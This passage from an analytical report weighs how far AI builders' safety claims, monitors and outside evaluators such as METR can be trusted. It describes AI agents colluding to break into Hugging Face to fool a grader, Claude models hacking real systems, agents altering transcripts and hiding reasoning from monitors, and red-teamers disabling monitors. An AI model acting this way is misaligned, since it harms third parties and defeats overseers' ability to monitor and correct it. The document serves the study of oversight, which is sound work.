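Even a tool with well-measured accuracy can be hard to use when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 transcripts is bad, and a monitor detects 99% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. In a million transcripts, it would catch 99 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flag 9,999 good ones. Reviewing the roughly 10,100 flagged transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person about 42 working weeks.

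The same monitor looks excellent when bad behaviour is common:

| How common bad transcripts are | Bad ones caught per million | False alarms per million | Share of flags that are bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

Goodfire's models cheated in at least half of their runs, which is close to the top row of the table. A probe for cheating can be very useful at that rate, since nearly every alarm would be right. Attempts by an agent to escape its restrictions probably belong much further down the table, and a builder watching for behaviour that is thousands of times rarer can't assume that a probe's alarms will be as trustworthy.

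A second check on the flagged transcripts can greatly reduce the number that people have to read. Suppose an AI reviewer examines all 10,100 and keeps 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. If its errors are unrelated to the first monitor's, about 189 transcripts remain, of which 89 are bad. A small team could read those 189 in a week. However, 11 of the original 100 bad transcripts now get through, compared with one when the first monitor is used alone.

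According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company's internal monitoring starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then a human response. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's production monitors build on tools that translate activations into text. Because full descriptions are expensive, these monitors presumably read only selected activations or use a cheaper variant of the method.

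Both companies have therefore found white-box tools worth using. This is some evidence that the tools are valuable but only weak evidence that they are accurate, because a first filter that takes little compute can be useful even if it misses a lot, as long as other monitors are also running.

Rarity also makes it hard to measure how much a monitor misses. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits its current internal traffic. Suppose the monitor in the example caught only half of the bad transcripts, leaving 50 among the roughly 990,000 it didn't flag. An auditor who read 1,000 of the unflagged transcripts at random would have about a 5% chance of finding even one bad one. The audit would almost always find nothing, just as it would for a monitor that caught 99%. Detection rates for rare behaviour therefore have to come mostly from planted or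 simulated cases, which raises the answer key problem again.

### What models no longer write down

Demand for these tools is growing because the main alternative, monitoring a model's written reasoning, is getting worse. OpenAI's November 2026 forecast that this monitoring will become harder is based on two abilities. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning could also plan something harmful that way, and one that can control its written reasoning could leave out the incriminating part.

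OpenAI found that models became better at silent reasoning as they became better at predicting text, and that some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Because these are all ordinary ways of making models more capable, a builder that wanted to keep written reasoning informative might have to give up some performance or find another way to get it.

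Newer models fit this pattern. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that monitors can tell less from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic likewise reported better silent reasoning in Claude Mythos 5.2. Neither company gains by admitting that its latest model is harder to oversee, so these reports deserve some trust. UK AISI, a government body, warned in May 2026 that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. In their December report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found signs of this in the institute's pre-release model tests.

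Records of what an agent did can also become less reliable. Henry cites METR's finding that agents in the Hugging Face incident made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

As models write down less of their reasoning, a white-box monitor becomes more valuable even if it doesn't improve. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 100 of every 1,000 harmful acts, and a probe catches half of whatever that monitor misses. The probe then catches 50 acts. If the newest models write down less and the chain-of-thought monitor misses 400, the same probe catches 200.

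But this assumes that the probe still catches half, which nobody can infer from the decline. The model planned the extra 300 acts without writing anything revealing. A probe trained on examples that people recognised from the writing might or might not work on such acts, which are also the hardest to collect for a test. If the probe caught none of the extra 300, it would stop 50 acts as before, and the builder would be much less safe than it thought.

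As models write out less of their reasoning, researchers also lose some of the evidence they use to check white-box tools. When a model writes that it is going to cheat, a researcher can see whether the probe fired at that moment. UK AISI says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. The loss of this evidence is a good reason to collect examples and test the tools thoroughly now, while written reasoning is still informative.

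### A result that could decide a release

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous hidden aim. It runs an audit with a tool that finds 15% of such aims and never raises a false alarm, and the audit finds nothing. The chance falls only to 8.6%. If the tool found 90% of such aims, a clean audit would reduce the chance to about 1.1%, which might well change the developer's decision.

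To show that a tool is this good, researchers would need many more models than the one in the auditing game. One team could train a large set of models, using different methods to hide different aims in some of them and leaving the rest without hidden aims. Some aims should arise from flawed rewards, without any document that describes them, and the team should train some models to conceal their aims from such tools. A separate team would audit the set without seeing the training data or knowing how many models had a hidden aim. The auditors would have to fix their method in advance, including which activations to read.

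If testers used the tool to find all the hidden aims in 30 models, they could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of aims like those. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 models with no misses. Testers would also measure the false-alarm rate by running the tool on models nobody had tampered with, because developers will soon ignore a tool that flags every model.

Aims planted in a model as a test might be easier to find than aims that arise naturally in training, so the tool would also have to work on ordinary models. Before each of a dozen or more releases, auditors could use the model's activations to predict specific faults that behavioural tests had not revealed, and give the predictions to an outside organisation. Most of these faults would have to be mild, such as answering in the wrong language, because it would be reckless to release a model flagged as dangerous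 just to test the prediction. A tool's results should be allowed to decide whether a model is released if the tool finds at least nine in ten planted aims, rarely flags a model that has none, and predicts faults in real use that the best behavioural tests miss.

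## How builders' claims have held up when outsiders checked them

No public test has yet shown an interpretability tool to be that good. Until one does, anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release has to rely heavily on its builder's claims, some of which are much easier to check than others.

| Kind of claim | Example | How outsiders can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | The model can't do a week of research by itself | Give it such tasks, although a failure may only mean that the tester set it up badly |
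| Safeguards | Our monitors would catch an agent that broke its rules | Try to get past the monitors |
| Aims | The model has no dangerous hidden goals | Search its behaviour, reasoning and activations for signs, since no direct test exists |
| Overall risk | This model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Examine the argument, since there are no past catastrophes to count |
| Promises | We will hold back a model we can't make safe | Compare the promise with what the company later does |

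Much of the public record comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own models since 2025, so many of the known errors are Anthropic's. Its rivals may make as many, but a builder's errors are unlikely to become public if it lets nobody check its claims.

### From evidence to "low risk"

A risk report is a builder's published assessment of how dangerous its models are. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In both, the builder uses test results and past incidents to support claims about what the model can do and how it tends to behave, then combines those claims into a judgement about risk.

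Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment. Among other things, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour. Anthropic thinks it is only "somewhat likely" that something would mitigate the harm if such misalignment did exist.

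The conclusion therefore depends heavily on pervasive hidden misalignment being very unlikely. Anthropic gives four arguments for this, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, these models' particular training, and its assessment of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic combines them to reach "very unlikely".

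Combining the arguments adds less if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a sceptic starts with a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each argument halves the odds. Four independent arguments bring the odds down to 1 to 64, or about 1.5%. If all four assume that the model can't tell when researchers are studying it, together they may lower the odds little further than one argument would, to 1 to 8, or about 11%. Anthropic concedes in its list of limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

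Another weak point is the claim that Anthropic has considered all the important ways a catastrophe could happen. Researchers can test a model for a danger they have thought of, but no experiment can show that they have thought of every important one.

### Sound conclusions, weaker arguments

METR's first full review of this kind covered a pilot report on sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by a model that contribute to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and also found an error in what the company had told it.

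METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad reasoning. A model under such pressure may learn to keep reasoning that way but leave it out of its chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. It investigated further only after METR asked for details, then found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. The first answer seems to have been an honest mistake.

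METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen their employer's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it managed to interview only one volunteer, which is weak evidence that all the answers were accurate.

The main disagreement was about what Opus 4 could hide. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought the argument didn't cover simple things, like noticing a test, which a model might do without writing about it. METR was also unimpressed by the auditing game with the fictitious Oxford study. The auditors had found common, easily triggered habits, and METR wanted to know whether they would catch something rarer and subtler.

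METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much damage. That reason gets weaker with every new model, so builders can't keep relying on it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places. Two months later, METR (2026) was much more critical of Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and too coarse to show much about risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

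If METR had only had the report's evidence, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted it because of what people had learned since, including its own test results and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field.

In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's October post, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

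METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusions while finding faults in its arguments. This is somewhat reassuring, but METR's agreement is only a second opinion, and outcomes can't yet confirm it, because a year without a catastrophe is consistent with either a tiny risk or a moderate one. If the true risk were 5% a year, 19 years out of 20 would still pass without a disaster, and a report that called the risk very low would look right in all of them.

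### Almost twice as fast

The sharpest disagreement was over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its policy sets an early-warning threshold for this. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

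Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with what METR read in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

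If the estimate of 1.97 was right, the public statement was true, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to its own threshold of 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, an estimate this close to 2 might already have crossed the threshold.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

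METR also made its own estimate. Most of its team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Part of their evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. When METR changed its assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, that ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

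METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the evidence can be interpreted in several ways, and outsiders can't tell which interpretation is right because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. News coverage largely left out this uncertainty. An Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), opens by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without saying that the estimate was a range and applied only to well-specified tasks.

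A claim about speed also depends on what the speaker is measuring. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, shows how this could fit with a doubling of overall progress:

- Models improve through better methods and through more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.
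- Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work done, so doubling it takes four times the work and tripling it takes nine times.
- The easiest discoveries come first. After several months at the faster pace, Cotra guesses that researchers would need to be about 10 times as productive to keep it up.

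These assumptions are simple, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. But the calculation shows that a twelvefold speedup for staff is no reason to expect models to improve 12 times as fast.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The company was more cautious in the filing for its planned share sale, writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

People who distrusted the builders also made mistakes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Insiders at the AI companies had been warning for months that progress was accelerating. Anyone who dismissed those warnings as marketing would probably have been further from METR's estimate than someone who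 believed them.

### Safeguards under attack

Outsiders can check a claim about safeguards by attacking the safeguards. METR did some of this work around its May 2026 study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study, which assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might start operating outside company control. It covered 16 February to 16 March.

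In its June progress report, METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher planned these attacks in private notes, and the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read those notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

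The test counts against Anthropic because the monitors were weaker than they looked, and in its favor because the models were less able than a person to exploit the weaknesses. That second result depends on models continuing to plan in writing, and the newest ones can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

In a similar test in the autumn, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI has said that its current monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack more than a day in advance, but these vulnerabilities make that statement harder to rely on for future incidents. It may well be true of the agents in July, which had no reason to hide from a monitor that wasn't running, but agents that knew about the monitor might behave differently.

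Some safeguards fail without any attack. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, highlights an eleven-month gap in one of the filters Anthropic uses against chemical and biological misuse. When Anthropic noticed the gap, it disclosed it and revised its past assessment of the risk upward. The company deserves credit for publishing this, but its assurances about the filter were wrong for most of a year, and nobody outside the company could correct them.

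### The Hugging Face break-in, told twice

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares them.

OpenAI's account covers the whole episode and is unflattering, which makes it easier to believe than a claim that the company had been in control. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible, which it announced publicly on 21 July. OpenAI admitted that it had missed the attack for a week and could have responded earlier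 to some of the signals.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' transcripts, concentrating on 7 to 13 July. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had found a shared message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

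Their most useful finding is that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated grader that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answers improperly. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. Media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test, which wrongly suggests that the agents were after the answers.

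A builder can lock up the answer key if agents want the answers, but it also has to protect its records of what they did if they want to hide how they got those answers. The investigators found that agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group.

The two accounts agree on what set off the behaviour. OpenAI found that agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident.

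Forlini notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the instructions that the company's researchers gave the agents and the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at a security conference. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, complains that OpenAI showed little self-reflection about its decisions or its safety culture.

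The outside report couldn't fill that gap, because the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out and didn't try to confirm it. So the public has independent evidence about what the agents did during one week, but only OpenAI's account of why the company failed to notice.

### Claude's unauthorised access, and the letter to Congress

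On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR.

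Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in February, and METR reviewed it in March. An early version of the model had already broken into someone else's systems, but neither organisation knew. An outside reviewer who works from a builder's records can't correct for an incident the builder hasn't found. METR had recommended in 2025 that Anthropic put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, because otherwise a report of no incidents means little.

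Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This search is much better evidence than the first, though it relies on one of the company's own models to recognise misconduct by the others.

Both the count of incidents and the explanation for them changed. In all four cases, Anthropic's testing partner had mistakenly connected the test to the internet, while Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not evidence of misaligned goals, but it later backed away from that explanation. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled some items on Nathan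 Calvin's list better, including the letter.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives a fuller account. It lists as causes poor operational security and two problems in the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic says it had described both problems in earlier publications about its models. The letter to Congress thus gave a more comforting explanation than the company's own research supported.

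A UK AISI test in July shows why misconfiguration isn't a sufficient explanation. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, with the model's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce how often it attacked. When researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. The model seemed able to recognise the harm and still attack, which neither a wrong belief about the setting nor ignorance of the harm can explain.

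In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were in a test, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

These events also affected Anthropic's assessment of overall risk. In February, it had rated the risk from misalignment as very low. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating to low in August, citing the hacking incidents. Anthropic had watched and tested these models for months, but it changed the rating in response to real misconduct.

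### Promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing and security. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping these commitments. On average, the companies earned about half of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. On the commitment to protect model weights (the stored numbers someone would need to steal to copy a model), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

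A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. A company may protect its weights well but say nothing about it, because a detailed description could help a thief. The scores are therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. Still, outsiders have little reason to trust a promise they can't check, even if the company keeps it.

A company can also change its promises. Calvin's list includes the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Anyone who had relied on those commitments as a safeguard in 2025 no longer had them in 2026. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That may be a good reason, but the commitments mattered most when they would be hard to keep.

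### How far a claim should raise confidence

A builder's claim that a system is safe is informative only if the builder would have been less likely to make it about an unsafe one. Suppose 800 of 1,000 systems are safe, so confidence in any one of them starts at 80%. Builders of safe systems always say "safe". Builders of unsafe systems also say it 70% of the time, some because they are mistaken and some because they want to sell the product. An audit then catches 80% of the unsafe systems that builders called safe and passes every safe one.

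| Stage | Safe systems left | Unsafe systems left | Chance that one of them is safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before anyone says anything | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| The builder says "safe" | 800 | 140 | 85% |
| The system also passes the audit | 800 | 28 | 97% |

The builder's claim adds 5 percentage points of confidence and the audit adds 12, but the audit adds that much only if it can catch unsafe systems the builder missed. If the auditors rely on the builder's own records, as METR did when nobody knew about the January incident, they may catch only 20% of those 140 systems. Then 112 unsafe systems get through and confidence rises to only 88%.

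An audit can also fail safe systems. If it fails 10% of them, it blocks 80 safe systems along with 112 unsafe ones, so more than two in five of the systems it blocks are safe. Confidence in the systems that pass stays at about 96%, but builders will have good reason to complain, and people may lose useful products.

In the example, a builder that says "unsafe" is always right, because builders of safe systems never call them unsafe. Real builders can have reasons to exaggerate danger, such as making a product seem powerful, but they rarely gain from admitting a specific failure. The admissions in the record, including OpenAI's week of ignorance and Anthropic's faulty filter and fourth incident, therefore deserve the most trust. Claims that a model *can* do something also deserve considerable trust, at least when an outsider can watch it do the task.

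Claims that a model *can't* do something deserve less trust. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability are saturated, meaning that its models now score too well for the tests to show their limits. It is sensible to believe a claim about safeguards only after a skilled outsider has attacked the system, and then only for attackers of about that skill. Judgements of overall risk have held up better than the arguments behind them, but they relied partly on models being too weak to do much harm, so a "low" rating for last year's model is weak evidence about the risk from next year's.

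Builders' least trustworthy claims are promises to act against their commercial interest later and assurances that a model has no dangerous hidden aims. Nobody can yet check the assurances directly, and Anthropic's first explanation to Congress of its models' conduct was too generous. A builder can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. But discounting all of a builder's claims equally would be a mistake. Outsiders who did that underestimated how fast AI was speeding up research. A funder who relied on their estimate would have expected more time to prepare than METR's later figures suggest.

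## What evaluators, audits and disclosure laws can establish

A builder's assurance that its model is safe is easier to believe after somebody else has tried to prove it wrong. How much easier depends on who did the checking and on what terms. An outside check can be judged by five tests:

- Access: the evaluator can see the models, records and staff that bear on the claim.
- Skill: the evaluator would recognise a problem if the evidence for one were there.
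- Independence: the evaluator doesn't lose money, friends or future work by reaching a conclusion the builder dislikes.
- Freedom to publish: the evaluator can tell the public what it found, with enough evidence for others to judge it.
- Power: a bad result has a consequence, such as a fine or a delayed release.

Finding a serious fault in a model may do little good if the finding is never published or the builder doesn't act on it. Suppose an evaluator has an 80% chance of finding such a fault and then a 50% chance of getting the finding published, after which there is a 25% chance that the builder fixes the fault or holds the model back. The chance that the check leads to a remedy is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10%. Perfect skill at finding faults would raise this only to 12.5%, but a law that made the builder act on every published finding would raise it to 40%. The example leaves out faults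 that a builder fixes quietly after a private warning. Even so, a funder should find out which step fails before paying for better evaluators.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to hold about 15 interviews and review internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. That adds up to a little over half a year of one person's time. METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented", according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

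Anthropic could still refuse individual requests, as Brinsa notes. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. That division would have been a good test of whether safety was a priority in practice, since any company can say that it is.

METR took no payment. It is funded by donations, but AI companies give it free use of their models, which in this case it used mostly to analyse data. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

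The arrangement did worst on freedom to publish. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR could say when this had happened and whether its findings depended on what was missing. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in research methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public therefore learned that METR thought progress had roughly doubled, but has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

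Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and people who fear a race between AI companies have grounds to share it, since publishing ways to speed up research would help every competitor. But Anthropic alone decided which information qualified. A second evaluator or a government agency could read the full version and say publicly whether it agreed with METR, without revealing the confidential information to competitors.

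### From a veto to redactions

METR's October review of Anthropic's case on misalignment had weaker terms. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under an agreement that let Anthropic block publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic did neither. METR made small edits after hearing Anthropic's comments and says none changed its conclusions.

A company's veto over publication can mislead the public even when every published review is honest. Suppose evaluators write seven favourable reviews and three critical ones, and the company blocks two of the critical ones. Readers will see seven favourable reviews out of eight. Evaluators may also write gentler reviews because they know the company could block them.

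There is some evidence that METR resisted this pressure. In May it publicly criticised the argument in Anthropic's February report on automated research. It released both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix listing the differences. It also said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed. Publicity thus gave METR a little influence, though only because Anthropic cared what readers would think.

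METR has also acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies shaped its study of four of them in February and March. The companies could withdraw without any public announcement, and METR set a high threshold for contesting redactions. After its work at Anthropic, METR noted that it could lose future access by criticising redactions, a risk for any evaluator that depends on a company's permission.

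The terms improved in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received desks, company equipment and access to Anthropic's internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can no longer veto METR's conclusions but can still require some redactions. The October review came out five days after Anthropic's announcement but under the old agreement.

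Greater access also makes an evaluator a more attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that it had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's systems from outside. METR believes they saw nothing sensitive. An organisation whose staff can read a developer's secrets needs security close to the developer's own, and a funder should include that in the cost of inspection.

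### Whether METR is independent enough

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company host evaluators such as METR. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says unequivocally that METR is not.

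Gyges objects mainly to METR's personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

Gyges also argues that METR's funding is less separate from AI companies than it looks. Free tokens have a cash value because AI companies sell tokens. METR also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, had paid for that programme. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money to reach METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

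METR has not hidden most of these facts, and it had already said that it never meant to claim to be an auditor or to provide meaningful oversight. Its published criticisms of Anthropic are better evidence that its judgement is independent than its friendships are that it isn't. Gyges also accuses Amodei of deliberate deceit in making the bank comparison, but the essay doesn't establish that. Still, disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. People who sincerely try to be fair can still find it easier to believe someone they know, and readers who can't see the redacted evidence can't correct for this.

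METR's small size is an easier problem to fix. It had about 35 employees, few of whom evaluated models full time, while Anthropic had thousands. In August, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months, which would let it hire many more people if it can find them. A larger staff could check more, but would still need Anthropic's permission.

That leaves power, which Gyges ranks last but which separates METR most clearly from a bank supervisor.

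| Test | METR's October review | METR's November assessment | US bank supervisors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and interviews, though Anthropic could refuse requests | The bank's records and staff, by law |
| Skill | Specialists in testing AI | Specialists in testing AI | Specialists in banking |
| Independence | Donations, free tokens and social ties to AI companies | The same | Public employees under conflict-of-interest rules |
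| Freedom to publish | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither | METR could state its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence | Supervisors keep most findings confidential |
| Power | Publicity | Publicity | Can order changes, fine the bank and remove executives |

Bank supervisors tell the public less than METR does. People accept this because supervisors can act on a problem they find without persuading outsiders. METR cannot do this, so the value of its work depends much more on what it can publish. Redactions therefore harm METR's work more than secrecy harms bank supervision.

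Legal powers are useful only if someone exercises them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review that April found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Placing a government official inside an AI company would solve the problem Gyges describes only if the official were willing to stop a release.

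### Who should pay the evaluator

Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and Accenture, a large consulting firm, which it is paying for the work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. It also notes that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation.

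A field experiment in India suggests that who pays an auditor strongly affects what the auditor reports. Factories in Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Auditors under the old system had tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Those under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories responded by polluting less.

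The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the central fund achieved by itself. It is also an imperfect guide to AI, because an inspector can measure a chimney again, but nobody can yet repeat a measurement of a model's hidden aims. Still, a second evaluator could check many of AI companies' claims by rerunning a capability test, attacking the same monitor or counting the same incident logs. When Anthropic announced its new terms, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A fund paid for by all the large AI companies, with somebody else choosing the evaluators, would improve on the present arrangement at low cost.

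### What the laws compel

A developer cannot cancel a legal duty because it dislikes the result. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws aimed at the largest developers. Most of these laws require a company to describe its safety work but leave the checking to others.

| Law | When it applies | What large developers must do | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
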